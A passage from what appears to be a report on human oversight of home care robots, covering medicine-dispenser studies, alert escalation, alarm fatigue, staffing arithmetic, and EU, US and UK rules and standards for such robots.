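| Before use | Whether the robot suits the patient, which tasks it may do, hard limits | Days | Diagnoses, medicines, and how the patient manages the controls at home | The patient changes and the approval does not |
| At an alert | What to do about a missed dose, a refusal or a fall | Minutes to hours | What happened, how long the patient can safely wait, how to reach her | Nobody answers, or staff stop believing the alarms |
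| Live | Whether to go on with a risky or unfamiliar movement | Seconds | Current picture and sound, the robot's next movement, a stop control | Attention drifts, or the connection lags |
| Afterward | Whether to change the schedule, the limits or the treatment | Days to weeks | Refusals, missed doses, gaps in the record, the patient's own account | Nobody reads the record, or an average hides a bad week |

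Most of the practical evidence comes from medicine-dispensing robots, because home care services already use them with nurses on call.

### How a monitored medicine robot works

The robot made by the Finnish company Evondos stands on a table in the patient's home. A pharmacy packs each dose in a sachet, and home care staff load two weeks' supply. When a dose is due, the robot speaks, shows written instructions and lights a button, which the patient presses to get the sachet. If she does not take it within a set time, the robot locks it away and alerts the home care service. A nurse can then phone her or bring the dose. Each alarm passes along a chain of contacts and stays active until someone deals with the cause.

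Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues (2017), in *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients’ Medications*, tested this arrangement with 27 home care patients in Espoo, Finland, for about four weeks each. Most lived alone, and 18% had said beforehand that they missed at least two doses a week. With the robot, patients took the sachet on time after 98.7% of 2,090 reminders. Patients left 12 sachets in the robot, and the robot failed to deliver another 15. When delivery failed, a researcher on duty brought the medicine within one to two hours. A service that checked only for patients forgetting their medicine would have missed the delivery failures, which were more than half of these problems.

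The pilot probably makes the robot look better than it is. Nurses picked patients who were committed to their treatment, the researchers regularly phoned or texted them, and there was no comparison group.

### Approving the patient, the task and the limits

Nearly all the evidence on these robots comes from people whom staff considered suitable. In a larger Finnish study, *Effect of robot for medication management* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023), home care staff offered the robot to people who took regular tablets and could operate it alone, but not to people with poor eyesight or memory disorders. The Espoo pilot did include three people with early dementia. Brian Marquis, the New Hampshire man whose robot reminds him to take his medicine, would probably not have qualified for the larger study, so a service that gives a dispenser to someone like him cannot rely on that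 study's results.

A patient may also qualify for a robot and never use it. In *A randomized controlled efficacy study of the Medido medication dispenser*, Hannink, ter Brake and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned Dutch patients with Parkinson's disease to usual care or to the Medido, a dispenser that messages a caregiver when the patient does not respond. About a third of the Medido group never started using it. Approval should therefore include a trial at home. The Finnish region of Päijät-Häme, which had 257 medicine-robot clients in 2022, starts everyone with a two-week trial, after which they can return the robot. In *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services*, Melkas, Judl and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff there, who said most clients wanted to continue. But some clients unplug the robot or mix up the medicines by turning it upside down.

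Different professionals should approve different parts of the robot's care. A doctor or pharmacist needs to review the medicines first, as happened in Espoo, because the robot will deliver them even if the prescription is outdated. The prescriber should also write down how late the patient may take each drug and when to skip it, so that the nurse who answers an alert doesn't have to guess. For a feeding arm, a speech and language therapist can decide which textures the patient can swallow, and an occupational therapist can check that she can reach the stop control from her usual chair. A relative can advise on where to put the robot in the kitchen but should not approve doses.

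An approval should also end when the patient starts a new drug, stays in hospital, falls or becomes newly confused. Each of these events should lead to another assessment, even if the robot is working perfectly.

### Answering alerts

How quickly someone must respond depends on the harm. For many tablets, a response within an hour or two is soon enough. Remote staff can't clear a choking patient's airway, so robot feeding needs someone nearby who can, unless a clinician has judged the risk of choking to be very low.

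Some dispensers alert families instead of nurses. *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home* describes one that waits 30 minutes and then sends a recorded phone message to a son, daughter or pharmacist. The Canadian protocol *Usability of an automated medication dispensation device and adherence dashboard* describes another that texts or emails chosen caregivers. These methods are cheap, but a message may go unread all day. The Evondos chain is safer because the alarm stays open until a person resolves it.

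Many alerts have nothing to do with the patient's health. For *Health professionals’ experiences with the implementation of a digital medication dispenser*, Kleiven, Ljunggren and Solbjør (2020) interviewed 26 professionals in five Norwegian municipalities, all of which had had technical problems. Dispensers sometimes locked while staff were loading them, and nurses who were used to working alone came to depend on technical support. A service can save clinicians' time by having a technician handle such faults, provided a nurse also hears about any fault that delays a dose.

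| Alert | Who can answer first | When to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed sachet, flat battery or lost connection | A technician, remotely if possible | To a nurse at once if a dose is due |
| The patient has not taken a dose | A nurse or trained care worker, by phone | To the prescriber if she keeps refusing or the dose is now too late |
| The patient may have taken extra tablets | A nurse or pharmacist | To emergency services if she is hard to wake or breathing poorly |
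| The patient coughs repeatedly while a robot feeds her | Whoever is in the home, who stops the meal | To emergency services if she cannot breathe, otherwise to a speech and language therapist before the next meal |
| The patient cannot start a therapy session | A relative or technician | To a therapist if she managed it last week |

In Päijät-Häme, staff can settle most alarms by phone. Some need a home visit, and staff rarely have to call a technician to repair the robot.

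### Watching and taking over live

Live supervision suits tasks where a mistake can cause harm within seconds, such as a first robot-fed meal. But a clinician watching from across town may still be too slow. If the video delay and her reaction time add up to 1.5 seconds, a fork moving at 10 cm per second travels 15 cm before her stop command arrives. The arm's force limit and a person in the room have to provide the immediate protection. The remote clinician can watch for slower problems, such as the patient slumping or getting tired.

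Medicines are easier to supervise by video. Staff in Päijät-Häme can guide a patient through taking tablets during video calls of about ten minutes. FinCCHTA's *Evondos® medicine-dispensing service* (2023), a Finnish health technology assessment, reports that a newer Evondos model has its own video link for this purpose, but it did not evaluate that model.

A company's remote operator may be able to take over the robot's arm, but someone hired to steer it should not make clinical decisions, such as whether a coughing patient can have another spoonful. Having a stranger control the arm can also weaken the patient's sense of agency, which is another reason for operators to take over only when necessary.

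People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A supervisor who watches ten uneventful meals at once will probably do no better, and if two robots need help at the same time, she can take over only one. Short sessions of live supervision at risky moments are a better use of her time than constant watching.

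### Reviewing the records

Records are useful for decisions that can wait, such as moving a dose to a better hour. *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness* (Unick, Mattocks and colleagues, 2026) followed 99 adults in Maryland who used a wall-mounted dispenser for a median of 830 days. A pharmacy loaded the device, which could send alerts about missed doses. Patients obtained 92.9% of their scheduled doses from it, a high rate for a group in which many people take only 50% to 70% of their medicines.

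That average doesn't show patterns that a reviewer could act on. Patients were less likely to get their doses at weekends than on weekdays, and in the morning than in the evening. Dispensing was also lower among Black participants than among white participants, and the reasons can't be determined from the study. A clinic that looked only at the overall rate would have no reason to offer a weekend call or ask a particular patient what was getting in the way.

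The researchers also removed every run of 14 or more missed doses (about a week or longer) because they assumed the person was in the hospital, on vacation or taking medicine another way. This is defensible in a study of habits, but a clinician reviewing the record needs to see those weeks so that someone can find out whether the patient was on vacation or had stopped treatment. The figure could also be too low, because patients could get medicine outside the device. Another 62 people joined the study but never had a dispenser installed, and the study had no comparison group, so we don't know how the 99 would have done without one.

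No dispenser in these studies could confirm at home that a patient had swallowed a tablet. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues tested a dispenser that films the patient taking each dose in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*. All 35 pairs of dementia patients and caregivers got the machine to dispense at least once. But the test took place in a clinic, the patients only pretended to swallow vitamin C, and several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. Filming every dose is excessive for a vitamin, but it may be reasonable for a drug that is dangerous to hoard, if the patient agrees.

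The refill visit every two weeks is a natural time for review. The nurse can compare the log with what the patient tells her and ask about the sachets the robot locked away. Remote glucose review works on a similar schedule.

### Staff time and patients' health

Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues compared 64 people who received an Evondos robot with 46 people in an area that had not yet introduced it. Staff made 878 medicine visits to the robot group over five weekdays before the robots arrived, and 66 over five weekdays two months after. The other group's count stayed at about 670.

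The effect on working time is harder to read. After adjusting for the number of visits, the researchers report a fall from 54.2 to 34.9 minutes, but the unadjusted average rose from 6.5 to 16.7 minutes. The paper labels these averages as minutes per client over five days. That seems unlikely, since each client had nearly 14 visits in that time, and 6.5 minutes would leave less than half a minute for each. If they are averages per visit, the totals are:

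before: 878 × 6.49 minutes ≈ 95 hours

after two months: 66 × 16.74 minutes ≈ 18 hours

On this reading, staff made far fewer visits but spent longer on each, partly because they were loading the robot and teaching people to use it. The total time they spent on visits fell by about 80%, not counting travel.

Fewer visits also mean fewer chances to notice swollen ankles or an empty fridge. The average time staff recorded for monitoring the medicines' effects fell from 0.39 minutes to zero after one month, then rose to 0.18 minutes after two. The researchers reported no harm but did not measure whether patients took their medicine. A service that replaces visits with a robot should decide who will look for the problems that staff used to notice during visits.

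Other estimates of the savings are smaller. *Värdet av läkemedelsrobotar* (Gralén, Nilsson and Lindgren, 2021) surveyed four Swedish municipalities with 229 users and estimated that each robot freed 45 minutes of staff time a day, or 28 minutes without the doses that coincided with another visit. Evondos paid for the study, which assumed that each robot dose replaced a staff handover of standard length. The study also cites unpublished Finnish research in which visits to 238 people fell by only 19%, from 11,669 to 9,424 over eight weeks. Many of these people probably still needed help with washing or meals.

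Robots can free up time without making the staff's day easier. In Päijät-Häme, the number of clients kept growing, so the total workload did not fall. The robots also took over the easy visits, which left staff with the difficult ones.

Evidence that monitored dispensers improve health is weak. Hannink and colleagues analyzed 87 patients and found about three points less disability on a 100-point scale with the Medido, a difference that could easily be chance. Quality of life worsened slightly more in the Medido group. Patients with more advanced disease improved by 14.7 points relative to similar patients without the device, but this was an exploratory result in a small subgroup. The researchers did not measure adherence, and they left patients who never started out of the analysis. In Finland, Digi-HTA (2019) found little research on the Evondos robot's benefits. By 2023 FinCCHTA concluded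 that the service met its criteria, but it relied on information from the company and advised choosing users carefully.

Patients may value the arrangement for other reasons. Norwegian staff told Kleiven and colleagues that some people went out more once they no longer had to wait for a nurse, and others enjoyed eating breakfast in a bathrobe without a professional watching.

Trials of remote monitoring in heart failure suggest that data help most when someone is ready to act on them. In the American Tele-HF trial (Chaudhry et al., 2010), 1,653 patients either reported their symptoms and weight to an automated phone line or had usual care. Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients had returned to the hospital or died, compared with 51.5% of those in usual care. A German trial of 1,571 patients (Koehler et al., 2018) tested monitoring with doctors and nurses available around the clock.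 There were 7.9 deaths per 100 patient-years with monitoring and 11.3 without. The patients and equipment also differed between the trials, so staffing may not fully explain the different results.

### Families in the dementia trials

An "autonomous" therapy robot may still need a lot of unpaid oversight. *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) tested a talking robot and tablet for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia. The robot led half-hour sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses pictures, sayings and memories to prompt conversation. A researcher helped with the first session when possible, and after that each household was meant to run one session a day.

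The nine participants completed 31 sessions, about half the number planned, and a caregiver was present at 16. Participants who lived with someone averaged 4.3 sessions, compared with 2.8 for those who lived alone. This gap understates the role of families, because one of the most regular users, a 94-year-old woman living alone, relied on her daughter to work the tablet. A 98-year-old man whose children visited only occasionally completed no sessions.

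| Main reason for missing a day | Days missed |
|---|---|
| No caregiver available | 10 |
| Technical failure | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Trouble with the interface | 6 |
| Other plans | 6 |

Six of the nine completed at least two sessions in the week, a common target for this therapy. In a large earlier trial of caregiver-led therapy, only 40% of pairs reached two sessions a week. But one week with a new device is a poor comparison with months of therapy. The one-week study also did not test whether memory or mood improved over time.

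A clinician did not need to watch these sessions, since a wrong answer about a famous face harms nobody. Families needed simple things, such as a tablet that starts without a swipe and a technician who answers the phone. Some relatives did more than help with the technology. When the robot asked one man about motorbikes, his daughter learned that he had ridden one before she was born. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) reports that 11 of the caregivers and professionals interviewed wanted to be able to join sessions, while three preferred to watch or supervise. A therapist could set the program and check in weekly, leaving relatives free to join for pleasure.

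*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, a robot that talks with people with dementia about their own photographs and life stories. Relatives enter the material through a website beforehand and can read a report afterwards, so they need not attend the session. They should also mark subjects to avoid, because a cheerful question about a husband who has died could badly upset someone when nobody is there to comfort her.

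### Can the staff keep up?

**Illustration 1: the workload.** A service looks after 200 homes, each robot sends three alerts a day, and each alert takes four minutes.

200 × 3 × 4 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 staff-hours a day

That is 280 hours a week, or more than seven full-time jobs before allowing for vacations and sick leave. The alerts would also bunch together. In the Maryland study, patients received more than 80% of their medicines between 6 and 10 in the morning or evening. If 80% of the alerts fell in those eight hours, the service would get 60 an hour and need four people answering without a break. During the other 16 hours, half of one person's time would be enough.

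If a nurse had to confirm every dose, each patient would generate about three alerts a day, since the Espoo patients averaged 2.9 doses. If she were alerted only to failures, 200 homes would generate about seven alerts a day in total, based on the Espoo pilot's 27 failures in 727 days of use. Handling those seven would take half an hour by phone, or a little over five hours if each needed a 45-minute visit. Patients chosen less carefully than those in the pilot would probably miss more doses, but the workload would still depend mainly on which events the service counts as alerts.

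Confirming every dose would take 12 minutes per home each day, nearly half the time a robot saves according to the cautious Swedish estimate. Watching three doses a day, each on a ten-minute video call, would use up all the time saved.

**Illustration 2: False alarms.** Suppose an emergency happens once in every 1,000 robot-days. The robot detects 95% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2% of days without an emergency. Over 100,000 robot-days, it detects 95 of the 100 emergencies and raises 1,998 false alarms on the other 99,900 days.

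95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

About one alarm in 22 is real. A service with 200 homes would get four false alarms a day and a real one roughly every five days. About once every 100 days, the robots would also fail to raise an alarm in an emergency.

| Change to the robot | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Detects every emergency | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
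| False alarms on 0.2% of days instead of 2% | 95 | 200 | 32% |

Better detection saves more people but barely makes an alarm more believable. To make alarms more believable, the robot has to raise fewer false ones, for example by asking the patient whether she is all right before it calls anyone. But a confused patient lying on the floor may say she is fine.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

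Staff who hear many false alarms may begin to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in five American intensive care units in a month. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action. A home service would get far fewer alarms per patient, so it may have less of this problem, but a nurse who has just made 21 unnecessary calls may well delay the next one.

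Automation bias is the mistake of trusting a machine too much. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled experiments on computer advice in health care and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Experience protects clinicians only partly. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists' accuracy in classifying mammograms fell from 82% to below 50% when they were shown false suggestions that they believed came from an AI system.

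A care robot may mislead staff more often by raising no alarm than by giving bad advice. If the screen shows a green tick beside each dose, a nurse may stop asking whether the patient swallowed it. One of the Norwegian nurses warned that alarms can become "false security" because staff stop paying attention, and that the battery may run out without anyone noticing. A robot should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and the service should treat a missing signal as an alert.

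### When oversight exists only on paper

Some critics think adding a human supervisor can make matters worse. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, so the requirement makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever was supposed to catch its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. A nurse listed as the supervisor of 200 robots, with no time to open their records, is in that position.

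The criticism is persuasive when the supervisor has to second-guess a machine's judgment all day. It applies less to a missed dose, which a nurse can check by phoning the patient. The care that a robot replaces can also be flawed. Norwegian staff admitted they had sometimes left a patient's medicine in the car when they were rushed. However good the robot's software is, somebody also has to be available to bring a dose when the machine jams.

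Green wants organizations to show that people can oversee a machine before relying on them to do so. For a care robot, that means checking whether the nurse has the time, information and authority to intervene. If she can see an alarm but cannot pause the robot, reach the patient or send someone, her supervision adds very little. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that studies of social robots in homes had paid limited attention to ethical and legal questions, so a buyer should not assume that the manufacturer has worked out who is responsible.

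### A written escalation rule

An escalation rule has to name a person, set a deadline and state what the robot does if nobody answers. "Notify the care team" does none of these. In the following example, with invented names and times, a woman who lives alone takes a heart tablet at 8:00. Her doctor has written that she may take it until 10:00 and should skip it after that. She has agreed to the list of people the robot may contact.

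| Time | Who acts | What they do | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The robot | Reminds her, and again at 8:15 | At 8:30 it calls her sister |
| 8:30 | Ruth Meyer, her sister | Accepts the alarm and phones her | At 8:40 the alarm goes to the duty nurse |
| 8:40 | Daniel Okafor, duty nurse | Phones her, asks what is wrong and decides whether she needs a visit | At 9:00 the alarm goes to the shift supervisor |
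| 9:00 | Leena Virtanen, shift supervisor | Sends someone to arrive by 9:45 | The robot keeps calling all three |
| 10:00 | The robot | Locks the tablet away, tells her so and leaves the next dose unchanged | The alarm stays open until a nurse closes it |

If a patient tells the robot she does not want to take her tablet, it stops reminding her and passes her answer straight to the nurse. If she understands the risk and still refuses, the nurse records her decision, tells the prescriber and closes the alarm without sending anyone.

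If she has not responded to the robot at all by 8:30, it calls her sister and the nurse at the same time, because she may have fallen. If neither accepts the alarm within ten minutes, the robot calls emergency services. A delivered text message does not count as accepting the alarm. The service must update the nurse's and supervisor's names at every change of shift. If nobody is on duty at night, the prescriber should avoid scheduling night doses that would require a nurse if missed.

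## What laws and standards require

Product law deals mainly with how makers design and test a machine. A care service goes further than that law requires when it writes an escalation rule that names a person and sets a deadline at every step. Which rules apply depends first on whether the robot is a medical device, and that depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

### Medical device or household product

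In EU law, a medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease or compensating for a disability. US law uses a similar test. Two robots with the same hardware can therefore fall under different rules.

| Robot | Probably a household product | Probably a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder robot | It announces lunch, a card game and the morning tablets | It reads the patient's blood pressure and tells her whether to take an extra tablet |
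| Feeding arm | The maker sells it to serve snacks to anyone at the table | The maker sells it to feed people who cannot lift a fork |
| Medicine dispenser | A box opens at times the buyer picks | It carries out a prescribed treatment and reports missed doses to a nurse |

The maker of a medical device has to supply clinical evidence, manage risks throughout the product's life and report serious incidents. The EU also sorts devices into classes, from I for the lowest risk to III for the highest. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or above, so a notified body, an independent organization approved by a government, must assess the reminder robot that advises on tablets. The feeding arm may well be in class I, where the maker usually assesses its own product, so it could get less outside scrutiny than the reminder robot, even though it brings a fork to someone's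 face and the reminder robot only talks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count sales material, instructions and technical documents as evidence of a product's purpose. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a disclaimer forbidding high-risk uses will not spare a company the stricter rules if its marketing encourages those uses. A company that advertises a humanoid robot helping a frail woman with her pills should therefore not expect to avoid those rules by labelling the robot "not for medical use".

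A care service can also change a robot's legal status by using it for a new purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, an organization that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the maker's legal duties. The original maker must then share documents and disclose known failures, unless it has clearly prohibited such conversions. A service that wants to use a household robot to manage medicines should first check whether the maker has prohibited this.

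### Which robots the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that AI used only for convenience, automation or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that picks a robot's jokes is therefore not a safety component, but software that stops its arm when a face gets too close is.

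Whether the oversight rules cover a medical robot depends largely on its device class. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, treats AI devices in class IIa and above as high-risk, but not ordinary class I devices. The feeding arm may therefore fall outside the rules. A dispenser that follows a fixed timetable may also fall outside them, because a simple timer is not an AI system.

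Most other robots that move are machinery, and the July amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers designing for oversight, but the amendment does not list Article 26, which covers organizations that use the system. A company running a fleet of household humanoids could therefore have robots with a good stop control but no duty under either law to assign a competent person to use it. National laws on care services may impose that duty. The machinery requirements may also apply to some class I feeding arms, since a medical device that is also a machine must meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical device requirements.

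A companion robot that infers sadness from a face or voice could be high-risk on separate grounds, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Detecting pain or tiredness does not count as emotion recognition under the Act.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older machinery directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law already gives protection equal to the AI Act's |
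| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in medical devices, and the matching machinery requirements must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The August 2027 decision could limit Article 14 for medical devices if medical-device law protects patients equally well, but it cannot limit Article 26, because the amendment does not allow such exceptions to that article.

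Older designs get a long grace period. A company that sells the first unit of a medical robot in July 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A large software update could end that exemption. Municipal home care services cannot rely on it indefinitely, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design has not changed.

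Medical-device law is changing too. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's December 2025 reform proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The original proposal would treat medical devices much as the July amendment treats machinery, so Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would no longer apply to them directly. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organizations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would mean fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. Under the present rules, a device that no longer needs a notified body also stops being high-risk under the AI Act, so it would lose the protections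 of that status as well as the independent check.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly about design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires makers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". A robot holding a drink to someone's lips would fail the last requirement if it simply froze. The maker must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

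Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the robot's autonomy and the setting. MDCG adds that the system must not be able to override its own built-in limits. It also advises makers of highly autonomous surgical robots to block human intervention at critical moments if it would put the patient at risk. Interrupting a robot that is lifting a patient out of bed can be dangerous too. Its stop control should be designed so that if she presses it mid-lift, the robot responds by holding her or lowering her gently, without letting go.

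The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. It must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system as the maker's instructions describe
- stop using it and notify the maker or distributor and the authorities if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
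- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

These duties would help address oversight that exists in name only. A nurse who cannot pause a robot lacks authority, and a service that assigns her 200 robots without time to oversee them has arguably denied her the necessary support. But Article 26 sets no staffing level and lets deployers organize their own resources, so a regulator or court may have to decide how much support is enough.

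Article 2(10), reproduced in a marked-up copy of the Act by Osborne Clarke, exempts people who use AI in a purely personal activity from deployers' duties. A home care service that lends a woman a high-risk robot must assign someone to oversee it, but nobody has to if her son buys her the same robot. The exemption is sensible, since relatives should not have to meet the compliance duties of an organisation, but it means that the patients with the least professional support also have the least legal oversight.

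### The United States

A US federal regulation defines a remote medication management system as one that lets a health professional schedule medicines from a distance, notifies the patient when a dose is due, releases the dose on the patient's command and keeps a record. It places these systems in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The definition is unusual in including the patient's control over the release, but it does not include anyone who has to respond if the patient never gives the command.

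Feeding arms are harder to classify. The FDA puts eating aids for patients in class I, but that category describes modified utensils and adaptors. It might not cover an arm that uses a camera to find the patient's mouth. The FDA generally does not regulate simple reminders if they carry little risk.

Three FDA guidance documents are relevant to the control of care robots at home. Their recommendations do not bind manufacturers, but a company that ignores them can expect questions when it applies for clearance.

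The FDA's 2023 closed-loop guidance applies to devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, as insulin systems do. The FDA recommends that makers define a fallback mode for when a sensor or the algorithm fails, and make clear to users which mode the device is in. It also warns that users may become complacent, lose track of what the device is doing, or lose the skill to take over. A robotic feeding arm falls outside this guidance unless it adjusts a treatment based on a body measurement, but its makers would do well to follow the advice on fallback.

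In its 2014 home-use guidance, the FDA advises makers to plan for children, pets, noise, power cuts and users with poor eyesight or weak hands. It also recommends locks that keep people from changing settings by accident. Such a lock should protect the dose limit without making the machine harder to stop. In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA tells makers to identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, then have at least 15 people from each distinct group of users try them. A patient with paralysis, her husband and a visiting nurse belong to three different groups, so a maker that tests only nurses has not shown that the patient can use the controls.

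The FDA regulates products but not how clinicians practice, so a cleared dispenser may correctly send an alert to a clinic where nobody is on duty.

### Technical standards

Standards turn general duties into engineering requirements. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, a maker that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, so makers have a strong incentive to use these standards.

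| Standard and edition | What it covers | What it adds on control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them | Stopping, limits on speed and force, and hazards from the robot's own wrong decisions | Excludes medical devices |
| IEC 60601-1-10 (2007, amended in 2013 and 2020) | Medical equipment that adjusts treatment from body measurements | How to develop the controller, including its fallback mode | Does not cover fetching or ordinary feeding |
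| IEC 63310 (2025) | Robots that support daily living in connected homes | Criteria for how well the robot performs its functions | Good performance is not proof of safety |

The revision of ISO 13482 widens its scope from personal care robots to service robots in general, so a buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to. The standard also excludes medical devices, so a maker that sells its feeding arm for people with paralysis can't rely on an ISO 13482 certificate alone, even though the hazards the standard covers, such as a collision with the user, are the same for a medical device.

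A certificate doesn't prove that a robot is suitable for a particular person, though buyers sometimes treat it as if it does. A certifier can confirm that an emergency stop works, but whether Jonathan Ko could reach it around a fork depends on him and his wheelchair.

### What the rules leave open

None of these laws and standards sets a minimum amount of control for patients. Article 14 gives the power to stop and override the robot to the people assigned to oversee it, who may all be staff, so a service could comply with a stop button in a control room and none beside the bed. The Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, and a robot that its user cannot stop arguably violates them, but this leaves patients relying on a court's interpretation and designers without the plain requirement they need. Nor do these rules decide whether a patient may choose the next bite, turn off automatic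 continuation or refuse a remote operator. Laws on consent and decision-making capacity protect a patient's right to refuse treatment, but they were not written with robot settings in mind.

MDCG points out a related mismatch in terms between medical-device law and the AI Act. In medical-device law, a "user" can be a professional or a layperson, so a patient who operates her own robot is a user, and the maker has to design for her abilities. The AI Act has no such category, and the oversight information it requires goes mainly to deployers. A maker could therefore write excellent instructions for the clinic but owe the patient much less explanation of how to overrule the robot.

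These rules also set no fixed deadline for answering an alert. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, so those instructions may matter more than the Act. An instruction to answer a missed-dose alarm within an hour gives the service a definite standard to follow, which a recommendation of "appropriate monitoring" does not. A buyer should ask for response times in writing before signing a contract.

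The law on compensation is clearer for defective products than for unanswered alarms. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that makers put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A patient injured by a faulty update can hold the maker liable without proving carelessness. If the robot worked but the nurse did not answer its alarm, the case depends on national negligence law and on who had agreed to respond. A written escalation rule would be useful evidence, including against a service that failed to follow it.

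### Britain and the argument over more rules

In Britain, a robot with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The law is less clear on robots that offer company, reminders or help around the house. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* says the UK has no clear framework for such robots in people's homes. The university's Massimiliano Zecca co-led *Automating the Home*, a 2025 report for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) that makes nine recommendations.

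Three of the report's nine recommendations directly concern control and oversight. The report calls for national ethical guidelines that explain what a robot can do and when a human has to oversee it, with an advisory group to keep them current. It also recommends that health services monitor how people interact with robots and give users a way to complain, and it proposes a dedicated regulator for service and assistive robots. The other six recommendations cover home safety standards modeled on ISO 13482 but enforced by law, data protection, research funding, public and professional training, compatibility with health systems, and regular testing with national monitoring.

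The guidelines would be the most useful of these for a care provider, because the existing rules are vague about when human oversight is required. But the recommendation leaves that question for someone else to answer, and the summary of the nine proposals includes no response times or minimum controls for patients. A new regulator could also duplicate the work of the medical device regulator unless the government clearly separated their responsibilities.

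The usual objection to more rules is that they would keep useful robots from people who need them now. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this in 2026 when they postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly on the grounds that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. People with diabetes also have reason to be impatient, since they built their own automated insulin systems years before they could buy one.

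IMechE argues the reverse, that policymakers are holding back the use of robots at home by not setting out rules and timelines. This is plausible, because a care service may hesitate to buy a robot without knowing what it will be responsible for. But there is little evidence for it, and the report's contributors offer another explanation. Flaig's *Robots are nearly ready to provide home care* quotes Alessandro Di Nuovo of Sheffield Hallam University, who blames many recent failures on designers who involved users only at the end. Regulation would not help if people did not want the robots.

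The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Requiring a clinical trial for every reminder robot would cost a lot and prevent little harm. It would cost far less to require that a feeding robot have a stop control its user can operate, and that a monitored dispenser come with a named service that answers its alarms. Both requirements address dangers that have already appeared in trials, and a maker that cannot meet them is not ready to sell the robot.

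## Testing the arrangement and loosening supervision

A robot that meets every legal requirement may still fail in a particular patient's kitchen when the night nurse is overworked. A care provider therefore has to test the whole arrangement, including the patient's controls and the people who answer alarms. The provider should start testing where mistakes can't hurt anyone and reduce supervision in stages, moving to the next stage only after the previous one has gone well.

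| Stage | What to measure | What counts as failure | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How bad each hazard is, and who could notice and interrupt it | A severe hazard that nobody could interrupt in time | The patient or clinician, by ruling out the task |
| Control tests with intended users | Successful stops, time to stop, misread commands | A user cannot stop the robot from a position she will use | The user or any observer |
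| Fault tests with a dummy | Time and distance before the robot is safe, and whether staff get the alert | An unsafe final position, or a dangerous fault with no alert | Any tester |
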